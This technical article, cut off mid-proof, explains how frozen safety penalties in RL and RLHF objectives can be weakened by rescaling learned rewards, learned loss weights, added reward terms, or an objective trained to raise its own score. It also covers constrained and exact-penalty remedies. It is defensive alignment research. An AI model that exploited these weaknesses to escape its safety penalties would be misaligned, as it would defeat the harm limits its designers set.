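# Freezing safety terms while learning the rest of an objective

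## What does it mean to freeze a safety term?

A frozen safety term is the part of an AI system's training objective that measures harm or risk and stays the same while training changes the other parts. The objective is a number that training raises, and designers seldom write all of it by hand. For a chatbot, nobody knows how to write a formula for "a good answer", so engineers fit that part of the objective to human judgements. They can then add a separate part for harm and leave it unchanged. This is attractive because the definition of harm stays the same whatever the system learns about being useful. Whether that definition still affects behaviour depends on what exactly the designer froze.

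### The parts of an objective

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for measuring how safely robots learn, came with an example that illustrates most of the terms. A self-driving car earns money for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. The *policy* is the rule the car uses to choose its actions, usually a neural network that takes in the state of the road and outputs a probability for each possible action. The *reward* is the money the car earns for its trips. The *cost* is the number that the safety term assigns to an action, where a higher number means less safe. Here it could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

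Traffic involves luck, so the same policy earns more on some days than on others. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, therefore aims at the *expected return*, the total reward that the policy would collect on average over many runs. When runs are long, designers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor just under 1, which makes distant pay count for less than immediate pay. Collisions add up in the same way to an expected cost. The general objective is then

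$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - w\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ is the situation it faces (a stretch of road, or a user's question) and $y$ is what it does there. The *learned reward* $r_\phi$ is the part that engineers fit from data, with adjustable numbers $\phi$ inside it. The cost is $c$, and $w$ is its coefficient, the size of the fine. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over situations and over the policy's choices. In a task with many steps, $r_\phi$ and $c$ stand for totals over a run.

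### Where a learned reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to fit a reward for a language model. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then train a *reward model*, typically a language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single score, to agree with those choices. They generally assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores:

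$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimise $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(\text{chosen}) - r_\phi(\text{rejected}))$, averaged over all the comparisons, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, points out that only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

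Once the reward model is ready, the language model becomes the policy. It generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most recipes also subtract a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. This penalty also has a constant coefficient, but it applies to drift rather than harm. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model behind the early three-stage recipe, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts for its reward model and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

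A *cost model* does the same for harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, because the rankings often conflict. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a complete answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

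The cost model's loss contains the Bradley–Terry term, with the more harmful response as the winner, plus a term $-\log\sigma(s \cdot c(x,y))$ for each response, where $s$ is $+1$ if the response is harmful and $-1$ if it is harmless. The extra term pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, so zero marks the border between safe and unsafe. The reward has no such reference point. A limit on cost needs one, because "no more than zero" would be meaningless if all costs could be shifted by the same constant.

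### Four things a designer can freeze

In the car's case, a designer can freeze the definition of a collision (the cost function $c$), the size of the penalty (the coefficient $w$), the acceptable number of collisions per thousand trips (the *cost limit*, $d$), or the rule that combines reward and collisions into one judgement. That rule might subtract penalties from the reward, or it might reject any manoeuvre that risks a collision, whatever its reward. Freezing a safety term is different from freezing a network's weights, which means holding some of a model's internal numbers constant during further training. Every weight in the policy can change while the safety term stays the same.

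Fixing one of these leaves the others free to change, and sometimes forces them to. OpenAI compared two ways of training the car. In the first, the designer sets the fine at the start and never changes it. The collision rate is then whatever training produces, and if the reward for trips is high enough, reckless driving scores higher than careful driving. In the second, the designer sets the collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. A designer generally cannot choose both, because for a given trip reward, the fine largely determines the collision rate.

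The rate is easier to state and audit than the coefficient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, observe that a limit is expressed in the units of the thing it limits, whereas a penalty coefficient has no meaning that carries over between problems, because its effect depends on the scale of the objective around it. Freezing a coefficient is therefore a weaker commitment than it looks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei had similarly complained in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied Safety Gym, that nobody can check before training which coefficient corresponds to a given safety requirement.

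Freezing only the limit also leaves a gap, because the cost function, which defines what counts as harm, may still change. He, Zhao and Liu found that constrained methods still produce violations even when the cost limit is zero, and traced the failure to the cost function. Their system, AutoCost, automatically searches for cost functions that help training reach zero violations. That search was meant to improve safety, but a designer who had promised only a fixed limit could switch to any cost function, even one that counted nothing as harm, without breaking the promise.

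### Two things that can learn

Training always adjusts the policy to the objective. If nothing else changes, the trade-off between pay and collisions stays where the designer set it, even if that was a poor choice. Training can also adjust the objective's parameters, especially $\phi$, and then the objective changes while the policy is still adapting to it.

For language models this mostly happens when engineers refit the reward model. A reward model learns from responses that an earlier policy wrote. As training changes the policy's responses, the scores become unreliable, and the policy can get high scores for responses that people would not prefer, which researchers call overoptimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the common remedy of repeatedly collecting comparisons on the current policy's responses, fitting a reward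 model to them, and training the policy.

The study used four rounds on small models, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, but a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every design. These results are good reasons to keep updating $\phi$. However, each round's reward model starts from the same base network with a new random output layer, so scores in rounds one and four are measured by different models.

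*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training. The safety term sometimes changes between rounds. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds and refitted their safety term, the cost model, along with the reward model each time, so it stayed frozen only within a round.

Training can also adjust the coefficients. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained language models on several objectives at once. At each step, their gradient-based method multiplies each objective's weight by an exponential factor, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The factor is larger when improving that objective also improves the others and when its own gradient is still steep. On mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, the weight on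 conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The weight fell because the model had learned conciseness quickly, not because anyone had decided it mattered less. *SAW* (2026) proposes a scheme that needs less computation for the same situation, in which a model masters some objectives sooner than others.

That logic is harmless for conciseness, but less obviously so for safety. In another test, Lu and colleagues had the model write code for database queries, with one reward for correct results and one for resisting injection attacks. The test for a successful attack stayed frozen, but the coefficient on the security reward changed during training. The learned weights gave better trade-offs between accuracy and security than fixed weights did, so a changing coefficient doesn't necessarily hurt. Lu and colleagues also prove that the ratio between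 any two weights stays bounded if the sum of the step sizes converges. The bound grows exponentially with the number of objectives and the square of the gradients' size, so it rules out a weight falling to zero but still allows a very large drop.

In robotics, search can rewrite the entire objective. *R^2E* (2026) traces a line of work in which a language model writes a reward function, a training run tests it, and the language model revises it based on the result. Eureka, the landmark system, ran this loop without human intervention. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to robots that move through crowds. Its starting reward had a large bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision and a term for the distance left to travel. The language model could change the weights, functional forms and components of this reward, and the collision penalty was not exempt.

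In simulated crowds with randomised human behaviour, the resulting robot collided in 4.5% of runs, compared with 7.9% for CrowdNav++, an earlier system with a hand-designed reward. With rewards from Eureka, the robot collided in 10.0% of runs. The same general kind of search produced a robot safer than CrowdNav++ in one case and less safe in the other, and the designer could learn which only by counting collisions separately.

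### Three ways to hold safety fixed

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected cost. A *fixed penalty* is the general objective with a coefficient that never changes:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi), \qquad w \text{ constant}$$

A *hard constraint* removes options from consideration whatever their reward. There is no coefficient, and so no price at which harm becomes worth it:

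$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,y)\le 0 \;\text{ for every } x \text{ and every } y \text{ that } \pi \text{ can produce}$$

Dai and colleagues first took this formula as their goal for language models. They then replaced it with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response meets a constraint.

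The average version belongs to a framework known as the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of decisions in sequence: states, actions, the probabilities of what follows, and a reward. The constrained kind adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. Ray and colleagues, who credit the framework to work by Altman in 1999, call it the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning. With a single cost, the problem and its usual reformulation are

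$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\;\text{ subject to }\; J_c(\pi)\le d, \qquad\quad \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the right-hand expression as the typical way to solve the problem. $\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty coefficient that training raises while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers while the policy is under it. Training has to keep reward and cost separate to determine which way to adjust $\lambda$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the common arrangement as two separate networks, one estimating future reward and the other future cost.

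A limit on an average permits unsafe actions if they are rare enough, and can even make it optimal to act at random. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. For the car, with one limit, the best policy may be to choose at random between driving fast and driving slowly, so that the average equals the permitted rate. Designers who find this unacceptable can use a stricter limit. Ray and colleagues list versions that cap the probability of a large total cost, the average cost over the worst outcomes, or the expected cost in each state separately.

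Holding $\lambda$ constant reduces the multiplier method to a fixed penalty. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) observe this in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* for penalties that protect policies against corrupted inputs, and it also holds for penalties on harm. If $\lambda$ is a constant $w$, the limit $d$ only adds the fixed amount $wd$ to the objective. Every policy gains the same amount, so the limit no longer affects how policies rank.

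## Can rescaling the learned terms cancel a frozen penalty?

A fixed penalty holds one number constant, the coefficient $w$. Nothing holds the learned reward to a constant size. Suppose that refitting multiplies every learned reward by a positive number $\rho$, the *scale factor*, and leaves the cost function and $w$ alone. If $R$ is the original reward and $C$ the cost, the objective becomes

$$\rho R - wC \;=\; \rho\left(R - \frac{w}{\rho}\,C\right)$$

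The objective $\rho R - wC$ equals $\rho\,(R - (w/\rho)C)$. Multiplying every policy's score by the same positive $\rho$ doesn't change their order, so the policy that maximises $\rho R - wC$ also maximises $R - (w/\rho)C$. Doubling the reward therefore has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty. The trade-off depends on the *relative weight*, $w/\rho$, so freezing $w$ doesn't fix the trade-off if $\rho$ can still change.

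A larger $\rho$ can never make the best policy safer. Let policy A be the best one at relative weight $k_A$, and policy B the best one at a smaller relative weight $k_B$. Each beats the other on its own terms:

$$R_A - k_A C_A \ge R_B - k_A C_B, \qquad R_B - k_B C_B \ge R_A - k_B C_A$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves $(k_A - k_B)(C_B - C_A) \ge 0$. The first factor is positive, so $C_B \ge C_A$.

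*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) makes the same point by describing how the penalty must change when the reward is rescaled. If two problems differ only in that every reward is $\rho$ times as large in the second, the same policy is best in both under the same limit on average cost. But the penalty coefficient that enforces the limit must also be $\rho$ times as large in the second, and a frozen coefficient cannot change to match.

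### A safe route and a shortcut

A delivery robot can take one of two routes. The safe route earns a reward of 6 and the shortcut earns 10. The safety term is 0 for the safe route and 1 for the shortcut, because the shortcut runs through a crowded square. The designer has frozen the penalty weight at 5.

At $\rho = 1$ the safe route scores 6 and the shortcut scores $10 - 5 = 5$, so the robot takes the safe route. In general the scores are $6\rho$ and $10\rho - 5$, so the shortcut scores higher once $\rho$ exceeds 1.25. At $\rho = 2$ the shortcut scores 15 and the safe route 12, so the robot takes the shortcut, even though it has learned nothing new about either route and the square is as crowded as before.

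The tipping point depends on how far the penalty weight exceeds the minimum needed. The shortcut earns 4 more, so any weight above 4 would have kept the robot on the safe route at $\rho = 1$. A weight of 5 is 25% above that threshold, so 25% growth in the learned reward eliminates the margin. With a weight of 40, the learned reward would have had to grow tenfold to do the same.

The penalty works only while the difference in learned reward between two options is smaller than $w$ times their difference in cost. It can fail even if the learned reward stays the same size on average, because the difference in reward can still outgrow the penalty for one kind of choice.

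### The pull towards the reference model weakens too

The robot above always takes the higher-scoring route. For a language model, the objective usually also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, with coefficient $\beta$, on drift from the starting model, or *reference model*. The objective is then $\rho R - wC - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, and the best policy spreads probability across its options instead of always picking one.

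Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give the formula for a choice among a fixed set of options: each option's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. For the two routes, the odds of taking the shortcut are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{shortcut})}{\pi(\text{safe})} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{shortcut})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{safe})}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{4\rho - 5}{\beta}\right)$$

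The table uses $\beta = 1$. Its last two columns assume the reference model takes the shortcut 50% and 1% of the time, respectively.

| Scale factor ρ | Relative weight 5/ρ | Safe route's score | Shortcut's score | Shortcut's odds multiplied by | Shortcut taken, from 50% | Shortcut taken, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.37 | 27% | 0.4% |
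| 1.25 | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 18 | 25 | 1,097 | 99.9% | 92% |

The probability that the robot takes the shortcut now changes gradually with $\rho$ instead of jumping at 1.25. Even at $\rho = 1$, where the penalty works as the designer intended, the robot takes the shortcut 27% of the time if the reference model took it half the time. A larger $\beta$ makes the change more gradual, but for any $\beta$, the penalty keeps the shortcut's odds below the reference model's only when $\rho$ is less than 1.25.

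Growth in the learned reward weakens the KL term as much as the penalty, so a reference model that rarely does anything dangerous is not a dependable second safeguard. Dividing the whole objective by $\rho$ gives $R - (w/\rho)C - (\beta/\rho)\,\mathrm{KL}$, in which both frozen terms have shrunk by the same factor relative to $R$. In the last column, a reference model that takes the shortcut once in a hundred times still offers real protection at $\rho = 2$ but almost none at $\rho = 3$.

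In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) analyzed the extreme case, where people always prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model then needs an infinite gap between the two scores, so the best policy never produces the losing response, however large the coefficient on the Kullback–Leibler term. Their argument concerns that term alone, but it also applies to a harm penalty, because an infinite gap in reward exceeds any finite penalty.

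Researchers who compare reward models under one value of $\beta$ have to account for differences in reward scale. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) first rescales each model's scores by their mean and spread on the initial policy's responses to make them comparable. A reward's design can also change the penalty's effective strength unintentionally. In *CodeGrep* (2026), which trains a model to find relevant files for coding agents, a version with multiplicative scaling in its reward had drifted 3.4 times as far from the reference model by step 900 as the version that replaced it (a divergence of about 0.31 against 0.09).

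But that result is only loosely relevant to $\rho$. The algorithm compared each response with others in its group, and *CodeGrep* attributes the drift to distortion in those comparisons. Algorithms of this family often divide the total reward by its spread within a group or batch, which cancels any factor that multiplies the whole total. The reward and the penalty have already been combined into one number by then, so the division leaves $w/\rho$ unchanged.

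### Preference scores grow with agreement

The policy cannot change $\rho$, because $\rho$ belongs to the objective and the policy only chooses actions. The policy can reach situations with more reward, and Stooke and colleagues observe that the balance between reward and cost magnitudes can shift considerably within one training run. But $\rho$ itself can rise only if something refits or rewrites the objective.

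This happens most often when a reward model is refit. Multiplying every Bradley–Terry score by a constant, unlike adding one, changes the predicted choice probabilities, so the scale of the fitted scores depends on how consistently people choose. Zhu and colleagues mention dividing all the rewards by a temperature, where a lower temperature corresponds to less noisy choices. Halving the temperature doubles every gap between rewards. A company could therefore produce $\rho = 2$ by replacing hurried annotators with careful ones, or with a very consistent AI judge, even if nobody's tastes had changed.

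If the robot's reward came from such comparisons, the gap of 4 between the routes would mean that people choose the shortcut 98.2% of the time when they ignore safety. The penalty stops working at a gap of 5, which corresponds to 99.3%. The robot would therefore enter the square if people rejected the shortcut in about one comparison in 149 instead of one in 56. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that, in log-odds, a small increase in a preference near 100% counts as much as a large increase near 50%. Going from 98.2% to 99.3% adds one point to the gap, as does going from 50% to 73%.

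Agreement is also a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without spelling mistakes to the same answer with them, so a reward model can assign a large reward gap to a trivial difference. A frozen penalty on harm is then weighed against a learned reward whose size reflects how predictable people's preferences are.

Longer training can enlarge the scores even if the labels stay the same. Suppose that some set of scores ranks every chosen response above the rejected one, so that the data are *separable*. For a pair with a gap $\Delta > 0$, the loss after rescaling is $-\log\sigma(\rho\Delta)$, and its slope is

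$$\frac{d}{d\rho}\big[-\log\sigma(\rho\Delta)\big] = -\Delta\,\sigma(-\rho\Delta) < 0$$

The slope is negative at every $\rho$, so a larger scale always gives a lower loss and no finite scale is best. Data can be separable even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response and the dataset contains three independent comparisons of the pair, all three favor that response 51% of the time, and the fitted preference is then 100%.

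Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three options. The first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a sensible estimate of the reward gap between the first two options. The single comparison gives an infinite gap between the first and third, whichever wins. The third wins with probability 0.27, in which case a policy maximising the fitted reward picks it. The fitted rewards therefore grow most where data are scarce. Zhu and colleagues address this by moving the labels towards the model's own predictions in each pass through the data, so that a single comparison is no longer treated as certain.

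Discarding unclear cases has a similar effect. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a model to answer medical questions, reports that in some sets of response pairs, experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to half the pairs. Conventional Bradley–Terry training discards such ties. Suppose that among twenty comparisons of one kind, nine favour the first response, one favours the second and ten are ties. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives the first response 70% of the votes and a gap of 0.85. Dropping the ties gives it 90% and a gap of 2.2, which is 2.6 times as large.

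The growth is likely to be limited in practice. The slope above shrinks quickly, and for the robot's gap of 4 it is about 54 times weaker at $\rho = 2$ than at $\rho = 1$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this fading as useful, because it concentrates training on pairs that are still difficult for the model. With plain gradient descent on the scale alone, each additional point of gap takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that reward models in practice usually underfit, because engineers regularise them, and that this underfitting keeps the Kullback–Leibler term effective. The scale of a typical reward model therefore depends partly on when engineers stopped training it. Slow growth is still a problem for a penalty with a narrow margin, and the robot's penalty fails after a single extra point.

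### What researchers have measured

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, come closest to measuring the growth directly. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into a score. The gap between two scores is the length of the final layer's weight vector, times the distance between the two hidden states, times the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the hidden states. Hong and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 51,200 comparisons and found that the length of the weight vector stayed close to 1. In two models with 3 billion parameters, the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew throughout a single pass over the data.

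The spread of those distances also grew, and a minority of pairs moved much further apart than the rest, so a single number $\rho$ simplifies what happens. *When Distance Distracts* identifies a mechanism that could contribute to this uneven growth. The size of a Bradley–Terry training update depends on the distance between the two representations as well as on the prediction error, so pairs that are already far apart get larger updates for the same error.

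Hong and colleagues restrained the growth by penalising batches whose scores did not sum to zero, which mostly affects extreme scores. The strongest penalty they tried raised accuracy on comparisons with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7%, but lowered accuracy on easy comparisons from 88.4% to 81.9%. Dividing out the size of the scores did worse than ordinary training in every test, so the size apparently carries some useful information. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also treats preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure, and adds a term to slow the growth of the score gap.

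These studies cover growth in scale during the training of one reward model. They do not track how the scale changes from one reward model to its successor, which a designer with a frozen penalty also needs to know. Wolf and colleagues' repeated refits gave every round its own scale, but their study had no harm penalty. Reward-model growth has therefore been documented, but the claim that it would cancel a frozen harm penalty is a prediction from the algebra.

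Objectives of the form that would be vulnerable are in current use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, maximises the raw score of a reward model minus a linear penalty on length. With harm in place of length, this is $\rho R - wC$. The reward model is fixed before the run, so $\rho$ cannot rise during it, but a team that switched to a reward model with more widely spread scores would weaken the length penalty without changing its coefficient. The average score separation between chosen and rejected responses also differs among the datasets that *Rufus-Air* considered, so the same coefficient can penalise length more strongly, relative to reward, on some prompts than on others. Other recipes bound the scores first. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) maps them into the range from −1 to 1 because raw Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit.

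### An objective trained to raise its own score

A reward model at least has to predict human choices. Imagine instead that $\rho$ is an adjustable number and that training changes it, along with the policy, in whatever direction raises the objective. The slope of the objective with respect to $\rho$ is just the expected reward:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho R - wC\big] = \mathbb{E}[R]$$

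While the robot takes the safe route, the slope is 6. With a step size of 0.01, $\rho$ rises by 0.06 per step and passes 1.25 on the fifth step. The robot then switches to the shortcut, the slope becomes 10, and $\rho$ grows faster. $\rho$ has no upper limit, and the reported score keeps improving as it grows.

Whether $\rho$ grows or shrinks depends on a constant added to both rewards, which ought to be irrelevant. Subtracting 12 from both leaves every preference between the routes unchanged, but the safe route's reward is now −6. The slope is then negative, so $\rho$ shrinks towards zero and the frozen penalty dominates everything else. Bradley–Terry training leaves this constant arbitrary, so a designer who trained $\rho$ in this way could get either outcome by accident.

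*Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) describes the equivalent problem for losses, which training lowers instead of raising. If training learns the weights in a plain weighted sum of losses, the weights quickly go to zero, because that is the easiest way to make the sum small. For rewards, the only support for runaway growth is mathematical, and few engineers would set up training like this on purpose. Such growth is more plausible in an automated search that rewrites its own objective and keeps whichever version gives the highest score. If the search instead compares versions by an outside measure, such as completed deliveries and collisions, a larger $\rho$ gives no advantage.

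### Learned loss weights

Kendall and colleagues had a practical reason to learn weights. Their network looked at street scenes and had to do three things at once: label each pixel's category, separate individual objects, and estimate distance. The losses came in different units, and searching for good weights by hand took days per trial. Their solution, *uncertainty weighting*, treats each task's errors as random noise with an adjustable standard deviation $\sigma$. For a task with squared-error loss $L$, the Gaussian likelihood gives a contribution of

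$$\frac{L}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma$$

The first term shrinks as $\sigma$ grows, which would make ignoring the task attractive, but the second term charges for a large $\sigma$. The two balance where the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{L}{\sigma^3} + \frac{1}{\sigma} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma^2 = L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{weight} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2L}$$

The weight is therefore 0.5 when the loss is 1, 5 when it is 0.1 and 50 when it is 0.01. It rises a hundredfold because the network has improved at the task. If a frozen safety penalty is added to this loss, the penalty's relative weight falls to a hundredth of what it was.

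Suppose the robot's scale factor followed the same rule, starting from $\rho = 1$ at a loss of 1. It would reach 1.25 when the loss fell to 0.8. At a loss of 0.01, the shortcut would score 995 and the safe route 600, so a penalty of 5 would make little difference.

The frozen penalty still keeps its strength against *proportional* improvements in the loss. Putting the best $\sigma$ back into the formula leaves $\tfrac12\log L$ plus a constant, and *Multi-Loss Weighting with Coefficient of Variations* (2020) notes that uncertainty weighting with optimal weights amounts to adding up the logarithms of the losses. Halving the loss therefore always lowers the objective by about 0.35, whether the loss falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.02 to 0.01. This is fine if the designer meant to weigh harm against proportional improvements, but if they had absolute errors in mind, the system will accept the same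 harm for ever smaller gains.

If the safety loss also gets a learned weight, that weight cancels the frozen coefficient. Suppose the designer multiplies a safety loss $L_s$ by $w$. The learned weight settles at $1/(2wL_s)$, so the effective weight on $L_s$ is $1/(2L_s)$, which doesn't depend on $w$. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) derives this property in general and presents it as a strength, because the choice of units no longer matters. The same cancellation appears in *REFINE* (2026), a method for learning representations of trajectories. One of its two losses has a fixed coefficient, and the learned weight at the stationary point is inversely proportional to it. A safety loss treated this way would still have some influence, but the amount would depend on the loss and not on the designer's coefficient.

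The evidence is mixed on how fast real weights follow the formula. Kendall and colleagues found that different starting values converged within a few hundred training steps. The uncertainty terms generally fell during training, and the final weights for category labels, distance and object separation were 43 to 1 to 0.16. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) found that weights adjusted much more slowly. In one comparison, a run with a poor starting point took about 90 passes through the data to reach weights similar to those of an ordinary run. Such a lag would delay the weakening of a frozen penalty but not prevent it.

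Weights that change with the loss are thus well established, but these studies used tasks such as labelling pixels, with no frozen harm penalty. The closest test with a security reward is Lu and colleagues' work on database queries, and their method rescales its weights to sum to one. *Multi-Loss Weighting with Coefficient of Variations* points out that uncertainty weighting has no such rule. One weight can therefore rise without any other having to fall.

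### Adding more learned terms

The learned side of the objective can also grow when engineers add terms to it. Suppose the robot's designers add a second learned reward, for customer satisfaction, and customers like fast deliveries. If the new term favours the shortcut by more than 1, the total gap exceeds 5 and the robot changes route, even though no existing number has changed and each term may look reasonable on its own. Terms that favour the safe route would have the opposite effect, so the result depends on whether the added terms tend to favour the same route. If $k$ terms each favour the shortcut by 4, the gap is $4k$, and the penalty already fails at $k = 2$. If the terms are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the typical gap grows only with the square root of $k$. Averaging the terms instead of adding them removes this growth, but a new term can still directly counteract the penalty.

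Xu and colleagues faced this problem in a medical system with many learned and rule-based rewards, covering medical correctness, usefulness, clinical guidelines, user feedback and formatting. They argue that fixed weights work poorly there because the rewards have different scales, and the largest signals can dominate the training updates. To address this, their system puts the rewards on a common scale using frozen statistics, then adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight where the risk is higher. However, they were concerned with many rewards competing at once, and did not test how many added terms it takes to overwhelm one frozen penalty.

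## How large must a fixed penalty weight be?

A frozen penalty has less influence as the learned reward grows, so the simplest precaution is to start with a larger weight. But the weight of an ordinary fixed penalty also determines how much harm the system accepts before the reward grows. If a designer could tolerate a few harmful shortcuts but raises the weight as a precaution, the robot will not take any.

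A *rectified penalty* separates these two decisions. It charges only for the amount by which the average cost exceeds the cost limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - w\,\max\big(J_c(\pi)-d,\;0\big)$$

A policy that stays within the limit pays nothing, however large $w$ is.

### Exact penalties

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that respects the limit. Its Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the designer loosens the limit. If the system may choose at random between policies, the multiplier also caps the reward that any policy can gain by exceeding the limit:

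$$J_r(\pi) \;\le\; J_r(\pi^*) + \lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

For a policy that exceeds the limit, subtracting the penalty from both sides gives

$$J_r(\pi) - w\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big) \;\le\; J_r(\pi^*) - (w-\lambda^*)\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

If $w$ is larger than $\lambda^*$, every policy that violates the constraint scores less than $\pi^*$, which incurs no penalty. Maximising the rectified objective then gives exactly the constrained optimum, which is why optimisation theorists call this an *exact penalty*. Multiplying the learned reward by $\rho$ also multiplies $\lambda^*$ by $\rho$, so the condition becomes $w > \rho\lambda^*$.

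Suppose the delivery robot may take the shortcut on at most 10% of its trips. If it takes the shortcut on a fraction $p$ of trips, its objective is

$$\rho\,(6+4p) - 5\max(p-0.1,\;0)$$

Raising $p$ earns reward at a rate of $4\rho$, so the multiplier is $4\rho$. The penalty is zero below 10% and grows at a rate of 5 above it. At $\rho = 1$ the best frequency is exactly 10%, with a score of 6.4, against 6 for never taking the shortcut and 5.5 for always taking it. The best frequency stays at 10% until $\rho$ reaches 1.25, so a designer who monitored only the frequency would get no warning before then. At 1.25, every frequency from 10% to 100% scores the same, and above 1.25 the robot takes the shortcut on every trip.

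An ordinary fixed penalty of 5 fails at the same point, so rectifying the penalty alone does not make it more resistant to growth. But with a rectified penalty, the designer can raise the weight to 40 or 4,000 without changing the best frequency at $\rho = 1$, because a compliant robot incurs no penalty.

The KL term, which pulls the policy towards the reference model, also changes the required weight. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that takes the shortcut half the time, this term pulls towards a frequency above the limit, and the multiplier rises to $4\rho + 2.2$. A weight of 5 keeps the frequency within the 10% limit only while $\rho$ is below 0.7. If the reference model takes the shortcut 1% of the time, the multiplier is $4\rho - 2.4$, and the same weight is enough until $\rho$ reaches 1.85. The constants 2.2 and −2.4 are the reference model's log-odds of taking the shortcut minus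 the log-odds of 10%.

### A bound based on the size of the reward

Nobody knows $\lambda^*$ before training, because it depends on all the policies the system could learn. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with a rectified penalty and a constant weight based on the largest possible reward rather than on $\lambda^*$. The paper proves that if the reward's absolute value never exceeds $R_{\max}$ and $w$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the policy that maximises the rectified objective has an average cost of at most $d + \varepsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as $\pi^*$.

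The proof is short. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the rectified objective, and let $e$ be the amount by which its average cost exceeds the limit. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$, which pays no penalty,

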